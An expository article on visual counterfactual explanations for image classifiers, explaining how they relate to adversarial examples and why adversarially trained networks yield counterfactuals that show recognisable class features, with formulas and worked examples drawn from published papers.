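# Visual counterfactual explanations and adversarially robust classifiers

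## What a visual counterfactual explanation is

A visual counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of an image that shows what would have to change for an image classifier to put it in another class. Researchers use these images to understand individual decisions of neural networks, because the millions of values inside a network are hard to interpret directly. For example, in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) took a photograph to which a network gave a probability of 0.95 for "bell pepper". They searched the images close to this photograph for the one with the highest probability of "granny smith", a green apple, and found one at 0.94. The differences between the two images are the explanation. They included marks that look like text, which the researchers traced to watermarks in the training photographs.

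Before counterfactual explanations were applied to images, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. They call the ideal counterfactual the "closest possible world", a term from philosophy, meaning the world that differs least from the actual one among those where the decision changes. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works internally. The explanation also doesn't depend on any causal fact about lending, because it describes only how the model responds to its input. For the same reason, lettering on an apple can be a correct explanation of a network even when it is a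 bad sign about that network.

### Classifiers, gradients and distances

An image classifier is a function. Its input *x* is a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, *d* is 150,528. The network computes a raw score $f_k(x)$, the logit, for each of its *K* classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

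$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the classifier's decision, and that probability is its confidence.

All of these steps are differentiable, so we can compute the gradient of $\log \hat p_k(x)$ with respect to the input. This gradient is again a list of *d* numbers, each the rate at which the log-probability of class *k* changes as one pixel value increases. A counterfactual search uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training uses gradients to change the weights.

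"Close" needs a measure. The usual ones are the $l_p$ distances:

$$\|x-y\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, with *p* = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and as *p* goes to infinity it becomes the largest single change. The choice of *p* affects which changes count as small. For example, changing one pixel value by 1 and changing a hundred values by 0.1 each both have size 1 in $l_2$, but the spread-out change is ten times larger than the single-pixel change in $l_1$ and ten times smaller in $l_\infty$.

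### Two ways to pose the search

Wachter and colleagues looked for the counterfactual *x′* of an input *x* by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

where *f* is the model's output, *y′* the output one would like to see and *d* a distance. The first term punishes missing the target and the second punishes moving away from the original. In practice they solve for *x′* with some value of λ, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to *y′*. For classifiers, Boreiko and colleagues restate this as minimising $L(k, f(x)) + \lambda\, d(x_0, x)$, where $x_0$ is the original image and *L* a loss for the target class *k*, such as $-\log \hat p_k(x)$. Here λ stands in front of the distance, so raising it now holds the image closer to the original.

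Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, replaced the penalty with a limit. For a target class *t* and a budget ε, their counterfactual is

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^d,\;\|x-z\|_2\le\epsilon} \hat p_t(z)$$

The counterfactual is the image to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target class, among all images that lie within distance ε of the original and have legal pixel values. Without the condition $z\in[0,1]^d$, the search could return pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and the result would not be an image.

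The second version is easier to interpret because ε is a distance, the largest allowed between the counterfactual and the original, and it is the same for every image and every classifier. λ sets the trade-off between loss and distance. Boreiko and colleagues remark that it has no direct interpretation, because the same value may leave one image almost untouched and transform another. However, the second version no longer looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the search keeps changing the image within ε as long as this raises the classifier's confidence. If ε is too small, the result may not be valid, meaning that the classifier may still not assign it to the target class. Even a valid result can fail to show the class, as when Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat and found that the change needed a larger ε than they had set. They prefer to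 let the user vary ε and watch the image change.

No one can solve either problem exactly for a deep network. Augustin and colleagues note that their problem is non-convex and NP-hard, and they run 500 steps of a gradient method on it. Every published counterfactual is therefore the best image that a search found, not necessarily the exact solution.

The target can also be the class that the classifier already predicts. The search is then for changes that make the classifier more confident in that prediction, which is useful when the prediction is wrong. Augustin and colleagues took a picture of a dog that all their classifiers got wrong and changed it in two ways, once towards "dog" and once further towards the wrong class. The second image makes the features that led to the mistake easier to see.

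Saliency maps and other feature attributions, which are older methods, mark the parts of the image that contributed most to the present decision. A saliency map may highlight the stem of the pepper, but it doesn't show how the stem would have to look for the decision to change. A counterfactual does. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, add that a counterfactual can also reveal dependence on colour or image quality, which a map of important regions may be unable to show. However, a counterfactual always requires a choice of distance or budget, while attribution does not. If a single counterfactual alters a feature, the decision depends on that feature, but a feature it leaves unchanged may also matter, as Wachter and colleagues stress for protected attributes such as race.

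### Demands that pull against each other

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, sorted 39 papers by the requirements they set for a counterfactual. It should be valid, differ little from the original, and change few features (sparsity). It should resemble real data, which the literature describes as lying near the "data manifold", the thin region of input space that real examples occupy. It should also propose only changes a person could make (actionability) and respect causal links between features, so that gaining a degree also adds some years to the person's age. Most of these requirements can be added to the objective as penalty terms, which then conflict with each other.

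Closeness competes with realism. Verma and colleagues draw two paths across a decision boundary to valid counterfactuals, a short one that leaves the region where the data lie and a longer one that stays within it. *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (2022) gives an example from credit data. The first search, which did not restrict which changes were possible, produced a negative credit amount. Requiring the search to stay near the training data made the counterfactuals more realistic, but less sparse and further from the original on the categorical features.

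Sparsity and closeness can also conflict, because squared Euclidean distance favours many tiny changes over one large one. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face that lies almost on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the decision may be a faint pattern of unrelated pixels, while a clear change to the mouth is larger but far more informative. They also object to image quality as a goal in itself. If a classifier relies on the background, a crude counterfactual that exposes this is more useful than a beautiful one that does not. This objection is fair for much of the literature, where most evaluations measure image quality and small distance. Bender and colleagues would judge a counterfactual by whether it follows the classifier's main tendencies, whether a human can understand it, and whether a set of different counterfactuals together covers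 the factors behind the decision.

Actionability, taken literally, fits images badly because nobody can act on a pixel the way an applicant can raise her income. For images, the person who acts is usually the developer. Once she knows what the classifier responds to, she can collect other training photographs or add counterfactuals with corrected labels to the training set. Boreiko and colleagues therefore use validity, sparsity and realism. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) use validity, closeness and realism, and add diversity, the ability to produce several different counterfactuals for one image.

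### Adversarial examples and robust classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier changes its decision although no feature of another class has appeared. Wachter and colleagues recognized that the standard method for making one, finding the smallest change that alters the classification, is also their method for finding counterfactuals. This caused no problems for loan data, but they were cautious about photographs and wrote that the field needed more research on the structure of natural images before anyone could rely on counterfactuals there. On a standard classifier, one trained in the ordinary way, the search does tend to return invisible noise.

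Since the optimisation is the same, only the resulting image can tell the two apart, and someone has to judge it. Augustin and colleagues put this into their definition. Let *y* be the correct class of *x*, and let *T(x)* be the threat model, the set of altered versions of *x* under consideration. An image *z* in *T(x)* is adversarial if

$$\max_{k\neq y} f_k(z) > f_y(z)$$

while an oracle, an ideal judge, would still place *z* in class *y* without hesitation. Väth and colleagues let a committee of other classifiers play the oracle, which they call a cheap and imperfect substitute for human judgement. It is imperfect for an obvious reason: classifiers trained on the same photographs can share the same mistakes.

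The usual threat model is an $l_p$ ball, which contains all images within an $l_p$ distance ε of the original. On CIFAR10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, a common choice is an $l_2$ radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which is too little to notice.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker can replace each one with the worst image the threat model allows. Nobody can find the true worst case for a large network, so researchers run strong attacks on the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Augustin and colleagues used an ensemble of four attacks at radius 0.5 and measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% for a standard CIFAR10 classifier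 that was right on 96.2% of unaltered test images.

Adversarial training is the most widely used remedy. It replaces the ordinary training objective with a min-max problem:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in T(x)} L(y,\hat p_f(z))\Big]$$

The inner maximization searches for the altered version of each training image on which the classifier does worst, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the classifier does well on that version too. In each round of training, before the weights are updated, a short attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to increase the loss. After each step, it moves the image back into the ball if necessary. Augustin and colleagues use seven such steps. Their 2020 results indicate the size of the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy: at radius 0.5, their adversarially trained classifier reached 70.4% robust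 accuracy, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 90.8%.

The budget of a counterfactual is usually much larger than the radius used in adversarial training. The same CIFAR10 classifiers, trained at radii of 0.25 or 0.5, produced counterfactuals with budgets of up to 3. On ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues used an $l_2$ budget of 12 with a network adversarially trained at a radius of 3.

### Measuring images and aligning confidences

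Pixel distances match human perception poorly. If a striped shirt is shifted sideways by one stripe, nearly every pixel changes, but a viewer sees the same shirt. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network, and its distances match human judgments of similarity better. Väth and colleagues propose using LPIPS to measure how close a counterfactual is to its original and, by comparing pairs of counterfactuals of the same image, how diverse they are.

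For realism the standard measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two whole sets of images. A network named Inception V3 turns every image into a vector of features. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of these vectors in each set, the distance is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

and lower means more alike. For counterfactuals this has a trap. Test images are realistic to begin with, so a method that hardly changes them gets an excellent score. Boreiko and colleagues therefore compute a second FID on counterfactuals that start from out-distribution images, which belong to none of the training classes and need a real transformation before they resemble the training data. The precaution proved necessary. Of seven CIFAR10 classifiers in their comparison, one trained only with random noise had the best FID on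 ordinary test images, 10.3, because its $l_2$ counterfactuals barely differed from the originals. Starting from out-distribution images it scored 50.7, and the best classifier scored 26.0.

Researchers also have to calibrate classifiers before comparing them. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Researchers compute it by sorting test images into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of images in each. They reduce the error by dividing all logits by a single number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so the classifier's decisions stay the same.

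Without calibration, one classifier's counterfactuals could look more convincing than another's merely because its confidences run high. On ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues found a temperature of 1.16 for a standard network, which had been overconfident, and 0.72 for their robust one, which had been underconfident. For two classes whose logits differ by 2, dividing by 1.16 gives the leading class a probability of 0.85, and dividing by 0.72 gives it 0.94. The temperature comes from ordinary images, however, and a counterfactual is an altered one. So the 0.94 for "granny smith" is useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not mean there is a 94% chance that the picture shows an apple.

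## Why the smallest change to a standard classifier's input looks like noise

An attacker who wants a photograph of a dog to pass as a cat and a researcher who wants to know what would turn the classifier's answer into "cat" are solving the same problem. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write it as a search for the input *x′* nearest to *x* that the classifier *f* assigns to a different class *y′*:

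$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\neq f(x)$$

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier assign an image to one particular class. A widely used one, by Carlini and Wagner, turns this condition into a penalty and minimises $c\,\ell(x')+d(x,x')$ over all images $x'$ with legal pixel values, where the loss ℓ is zero or less exactly when the classifier assigns $x'$ to the target class. Apart from the choice of loss, this is the penalty form of the counterfactual search. The budget form is also an attack, since Augustin and colleagues compute their counterfactuals by running Auto-PGD, a program for testing robustness, towards the target class.

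Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how closely the answers agree when the score is linear, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest $l_2$ step to the decision boundary, where the score is 0, changes the input by

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Wachter's objective, with a target score *s*, squared Euclidean distance and a weight λ on that distance, has the solution

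$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2+\lambda}\,w$$

Both steps run along *w*, and when *s* = 0, they become identical as λ approaches 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on tables of personal data, including census records of 48,842 people and bail records of 10,000 defendants. For neural networks, the average rank correlation between Wachter's changes and those of the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order. They ended by asking whether decision makers who provide counterfactuals are tricking their own models.

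Wachter and colleagues could tolerate the equivalence because their models had few inputs. One predicted law students' grades from three variables (race, earlier grades and an entrance exam), and the other predicted the risk of diabetes from eight. Even so, some of their first results made no sense. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. They fixed this by rescaling the distance, and for the diabetes model they also kept each variable within the range of the training data. They could do this because every input had a name and a known range, which made impossible values easy to spot. In a photograph, all 150,528 values can be valid even when the change as a whole is meaningless.

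### How tiny changes add up

The number of inputs also matters for a purely arithmetical reason, which a linear classifier shows best. Suppose that its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", and that each of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now move every pixel value by 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each value adds only 0.00004 to the score, but together they add

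$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times \tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9$$

With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, that is enough to take the classifier from 5% "cat" to 95% "cat". The $l_2$ size of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 1.5$$

which is an eighth of the budget of 12 that Boreiko and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. Nobody can see a shift of one brightness level.

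This invisible change is also the correct solution to the search problem. For a linear score, the smallest $l_2$ change with a given effect is a multiple of the weight vector, and since all the weights here have the same size, it spreads evenly over the whole image. A change that a person could recognise, such as a different ear, is confined to part of the image. If only 1% of the values can change, each has to move by 100 brightness levels to have the same effect, and the $l_2$ size rises to 15. The search therefore produces noise instead of a different ear whenever noise can reach the same score.

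The small steps add up to a large change in the score only if each step's direction matches the sign of its weight. If each value moved up or down by one level at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.015. This is why a classifier can cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on a much fainter pattern computed to change its score. The effect also depends on the number of inputs. With three inputs instead of 150,528, the same weights and matching steps would change the score by about 0.0001, so small steps in a table with few columns don't add up to a large change.

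Part of this carries over to deep networks. Near a given image $x$, a network's score is approximately $f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top\delta$, so the gradient takes the place of the weights, and many small contributions can add up in the same way. Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by this near-linearity. Tanay and Griffin objected that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, and attributed them to decision boundaries that are tilted relative to the data and so lie a short step away from the real images.

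The linear example supports their objection. With weights of 0.0001, the same change to all 150,528 values would move the score by only 0.06. Having many inputs is therefore not enough. The steepness of the score relative to the distance between real images of the two classes also matters. If the weights were proportional to the difference between the average cat and the average dog, and the boundary lay midway, the smallest change that made the classifier call the average dog a cat would move it halfway to the average cat, which people would see. The ordinary training loss has no term for altered images, so nothing in it keeps the score flat in directions in which real photographs never vary.

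The figure of 5.9 doesn't apply to real networks, where the rise in confidence has to be measured. A network's gradient differs from image to image and changes as an attack modifies the image, so attacks recompute it after every step.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search on a standard classifier, taking one image towards each of two classes. Both times the classifier became very confident straight away, and only high-frequency noise appeared in the picture, meaning fine variation from one pixel to the next that forms no shape. This is a single example, but their attacks on large numbers of test images indicate how common the weakness is. At an $l_2$ radius of 0.5, their standard classifiers stayed correct on 0.9% of images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 0.0% in CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, they stayed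 correct on 0.0% at a radius of 3.5. These results show that the nearest decision boundary is almost always very close, but they don't prove that the classifier can be pushed with high confidence into any chosen class, because the attacks only had to make it wrong.

A larger budget doesn't make the change look less like noise. In the linear example, a budget of 12 would change the score by about 47, all through the same pattern. Using the gradient to guide a diffusion model, a generator that builds pictures by removing noise step by step, doesn't help either, because a standard classifier's gradient guides it poorly for the same reason.

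### Attempts to separate explanation from attack

If explaining a classifier and fooling it use the same formula, something else must distinguish them. Wachter and colleagues suggested that researchers on attacks used the wrong distance measures, which favour small changes to many variables over large changes to a few. They also suggested that the altered images weren't "possible worlds", because they lay slightly outside the space of real images.

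Browne and Swift reject both. Against the first, they cite Su and colleagues, who found that changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to push a network into at least one wrong class. Such a change is as sparse as possible, and a viewer can find it, but it explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so they can exist as physical objects and therefore belong to a possible world.

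Their own answer is that the inputs lack semantics, meaning a reliable relation to a concept people have. "If your income had been £45,000" is informative because income means something to a person, whereas the redness of one pixel doesn't, and the things that matter to a person are spread over many pixels. They conclude that counterfactuals for images have to wait until researchers can interpret the hidden layers of networks. An explanation might then be that the network classified the image as a building because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that it would have classified the image as a car if the activation had been 0.87. They admit that many neurons don't have such a clear meaning. One that researchers had examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

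I would expect this account to rule out every counterfactual made by changing pixels directly, and that is too much.

Augustin and colleagues search the same pixels by the same method, but with a robust classifier, pointed ears and antlers appear in the pictures. The pixels are no more meaningful than before, so the problem must lie in the function the classifier computes from them. Freiesleben also argues against blaming the pixels' lack of meaning, using adversarial examples whose inputs are meaningful. A loan applicant might fool a bank's model into approving her loan by claiming two more pets than she owns, even though everybody understands what a pet is.

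Freiesleben distinguishes adversarials from counterfactuals by misclassification. He defines a counterfactual as the nearest input to the original that the model puts in a different class, whether or not that class is correct. An adversarial is an input within some distance ε of the original that the model puts in a different class that is also wrong. To show that the concepts differ, he imagines a classifier that correctly labels every image that has a true label. The nearest image to a handwritten 3 that this classifier puts in another class might be a 9 that looks much like the 3. The 9 is a good counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarials because it misclassifies nothing. The two concepts must therefore differ, even though the same search can find both.

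He also explains why the search so often finds classifier errors when the inputs are images. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point with a different label is therefore likely to be in a region that training never covered, where the classifier is unreliable.

The argument shows that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't rule out noise as a counterfactual. An image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example if it is the nearest one with a different label and that label is wrong. Freiesleben's second criterion favours the noise, because it requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input. He requires this with good reason, since an applicant who sees a slightly more distant alternative that also changes her gender will think that gender mattered when it may not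 have. Taken strictly, though, the criterion would exclude the images that Augustin and colleagues compute, which use the full distance allowed rather than the least needed to change the label. Freiesleben accepts that such images may still be relevant explanations.

Ambiguous images are a difficult case for these accounts. Suppose half of readers see a scrawled digit as a 4 and half as a 9, and the classifier labels it 4. One search changes the label to 9 by adding invisible noise. Another does so by adding a short stroke that closes the top of the digit. With the stroke added, readers still disagree, but more of them now see a 9.

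- Freiesleben accepts that an input has no true label when experts disagree about it. Neither altered digit can then be misclassified, so neither is adversarial, although the first is exactly the kind of trick the word is meant for.
- The ideal judge in Augustin and colleagues' definition could not place either digit in its original class without hesitation, so the noise escapes again.
- For Browne and Swift, both changes are changes to meaningless pixels. Read strictly, their account rejects the stroke along with the noise, although any reader can see what the stroke does.
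- The bounds that Pawelczyk and colleagues prove become tighter as the original score approaches the target score. An ambiguous digit probably lies near the boundary, so this is where attack and counterfactual should agree most, and the comparison can't tell the stroke from the noise.

The first two definitions fail because they judge only the final image. A better test is to compare the original and changed images and ask whether a feature of the new class has appeared. The stroke passes this test and the noise fails it, and nobody needs to know the true label. But the test requires a person to look, and people don't always perceive a clear line between features and noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people had to guess which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed well above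 chance. Choosing between offered labels is much easier than recognising an object unprompted, but the result means at least some adversarial images contain something people can perceive.

### Whether the noise is the faithful explanation

A more serious objection to dismissing the noise is that it may show what the classifier uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the class well, and that classifiers learn these patterns because standard training rewards anything that predicts.

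They define a feature as any function *g* from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

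A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, how furry an animal looks could be a robust feature, while a faint texture that happens to correlate with dogs could be a non-robust one.

To test whether such features exist, they picked a random target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier gave that class, and labelled it with the target. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "dog" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on the reduced ImageNet. Networks trained on the original data reached 95.3% and 96.6%.

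A harsher version of the experiment used a fixed rule to choose the target, so that all images of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would apply that rule to the test images and get nearly all of them wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly on CIFAR10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. So the perturbations contained real information about what dogs and frogs look like in photographs, and the network could use it on unaltered images.

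If a standard classifier recognises dogs partly by a texture that people can't see, then a counterfactual that adds this texture is accurate, even if it looks like noise, and one that adds floppy ears may misrepresent what the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and that methods that force explanations to look sensible hide part of what the model uses.

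It is less clear how much of the noise deserves this defence. Ilyas and colleagues themselves report that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and from which a network can't learn to classify real images. They also cite Goh, who found that visible features leak into the randomly labelled training set and account for a small part of the resulting accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) generalises Nakkiran's point by distinguishing adversarial samples that add or remove features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. The two kinds look alike to a person, but the difference matters a good deal for an explanation. Noise that adds or removes features reveals something the classifier learned from its training images and that another network would probably learn too, while a bug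 is specific to one network and may vanish after retraining.

There is a further limit, which applies even to noise made entirely of real features. The smallest change finds what is cheapest to alter, and that need not be what contributed most to the decision. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case with two classes that follow normal distributions, and a small example of that kind, with invented numbers, makes the point. Let feature A average +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Let feature B average +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and let the two vary independently. People see A and can't see B. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives

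$$\text{score}=6.25\,A+40\,B$$

Using B along with A reduces the error rate from about 0.6% to about 0.07%. For a typical dog, A, the visible feature, contributes 6.25 to the score, and B contributes 4. Yet the shortest step to the boundary barely changes A, from 1 to 0.96, while B goes from 0.1 to −0.15. Flipping the decision by changing A alone would take a step six and a half times as long. Someone who took the smallest change as a full account of the decision would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses almost nothing but B.

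The noise is faithful in the narrow sense that it correctly shows how the classifier responds to one nearby input. It doesn't show how much each feature counted in the original decision, and neither does any other smallest-change counterfactual, even one that looks realistic.

The other reply is that an explanation has to be useful to somebody. Wachter and colleagues named three uses for the person affected by a decision: understanding it, contesting it, and changing something to get a better result next time. Freiesleben makes usefulness to people part of his definition, counting a counterfactual as an explanation only when someone presents it in a form that a person can understand. Noise doesn't meet these requirements. A developer who sees that a faint speckle turns "dog" into "cat" doesn't know which photographs to collect or which labels to check. She does learn that her classifier is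 fragile, but she could have learned that from an ordinary robustness test, and the speckle would look much the same to her whatever the classifier had learned.

This reply is sound, but anyone who makes it must accept that an explanation can be accurate and useless, and therefore that a clear, convincing picture may leave out things the classifier depends on. A standard classifier will still use invisible patterns, however much people want usable pictures. If a developer restricts the search to changes that people can see, she learns only about the visible part of the classifier's behaviour and should present the result that way. If she trains a different classifier that no longer relies on the invisible patterns, the pictures can be both readable and accurate, but they explain the new classifier, not the old one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes that when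 Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images, the networks became less vulnerable but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

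## How adversarial training makes class features appear

An invisible change can alter a standard classifier's prediction because the classifier relies on patterns that a small step can reverse. Adversarial training removes the advantage of relying on them. For example, if a faint texture counts towards "dog" and a change within the allowed distance can turn it into a texture typical of cats, the attack that runs before each update will make that change. In the altered photograph, the texture counts against the correct label, so the update reduces the network's reliance on it. The network can still rely on floppy ears, because no change of that size can turn them into pointed ones. After many updates, the network gives nearly the same prediction throughout the ball around a typical photograph and bases it on patterns the attack can't reverse.

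Adversarial training does not change the counterfactual search, but the noise that works on a standard classifier now has little effect. The search can achieve more within its budget by altering the patterns that the classifier still uses. Altering these patterns requires larger changes, which a viewer is more likely to see.

In the earlier two-feature example, feature A averaged +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and feature B, which people can't see, averaged +0.1 and −0.1. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.2, a typical dog's A falls from 1 to 0.8 at worst and still indicates a dog, but its B can fall from 0.1 to −0.1, the typical value for a cat. Under this attack, any weight on B does more harm than good, so the best classifier ignores B. The shortest step from the typical dog to the boundary now changes only A, from 1 to 0. This step is four times as long as before, and all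 of it is visible. The classifier also makes more errors on unaltered images, because B was useful for classifying them.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Photographs have far more than two features, and most of them say very little about the class on their own. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a simple case of this kind. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability *p*, for example 0.95, and has the opposite sign otherwise. In addition there are *d* weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

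$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Take $\eta=3/\sqrt d$ and *d* = 10,000, so that η is 0.03. Someone who guessed the label from a single weak feature would be right 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Averaging all of them keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average therefore lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label with probability

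$$\Pr\big[\mathcal N(\eta,\tfrac1d)>0\big]=\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The strong feature alone gives only 95%, so ordinary training has every reason to use the weak ones.

An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, here 0.06, shifts each weak feature against the label, which changes the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they have in the other class, and the accuracy of averaging them drops from 99.9% to about 0.1%. This happens even though the shift is small compared with the standard deviation of a weak feature, which is 1, and with the change of 2 that would turn $x_1$ from +1 into −1.

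Adversarial training should make a linear classifier put all its weight on the strong feature, $x_1$. A weak feature with weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i\eta$ to the correct side on average, but the attacker can take away $2\eta|w_i|$. That leaves at most $-\eta|w_i|$, so any nonzero weight hurts. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so it contributes $0.9\,w_1$ on average, and the attacker can take away only $0.06\,w_1$. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep a wide margin between the classes, with slightly stronger weak features ($\eta\ge 4/\sqrt d$). Ordinary training gives it more than 99% accuracy on unaltered data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives it accuracy *p* with or without an attack, as long as the attacker moves each feature by less than 1.

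No cleverer classifier could keep both advantages. In this distribution, a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can shift features by 2η. With *p* = 0.95, 99% accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The reason is that the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier can exceed 95% only by overruling it when the weak features disagree. The attacker produces that disagreement on purpose. He takes a case where the strong feature is right and shifts the weak ones to the other side, and the result looks exactly like a genuine case where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier overrules the strong feature there too, and makes a mistake. More training data wouldn't help, since the bound also covers the best classifier possible.

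Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then trained a standard classifier on only the well-correlated pixels, and it was robust even though its training included no adversarial examples. Removing the weakly correlated pixels was enough to produce robustness, which is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in linear classifiers.

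### Whether the surviving features are those people use

The toy case explains which features lose their value but gives no reason to think that people use the remaining ones. The strong feature could stand for floppy ears, or equally for a watermark or the grass behind a cow, since both are hard to remove with a small change. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust classifiers come closer to human vision because people also ignore small changes to pixels. This argument is sensible but limited, because two observers can ignore the same noise and still attend to different things in the rest of the picture.

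Adversarial training constrains the classifier only within a small ball around each training image, but the counterfactual search has a larger budget and works mostly outside that ball. At the ImageNet training radius of 3 in $l_2$, noise spread evenly over the image shifts each value by only 2 brightness levels. A classifier that kept its prediction everywhere inside the ball and changed it just outside would satisfy the training objective, yet invisible noise would still fool it. This cannot happen with a linear classifier's zero weights, because they are zero everywhere. A deep network has no such guarantee, so only experiments can show whether what it learned inside the ball carries over to larger changes.

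Researchers also disagree about why the changes come to resemble real objects. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper about generating images with classifiers, describes two accounts. The first is that adversarial training makes the network learn more high-level features, which makes it possible to work backwards from its output to an image. The second, a conjecture by Kim and colleagues, is that adversarial training keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. The argument from weak features explains why the noise disappears and is compatible with either account of what replaces it.

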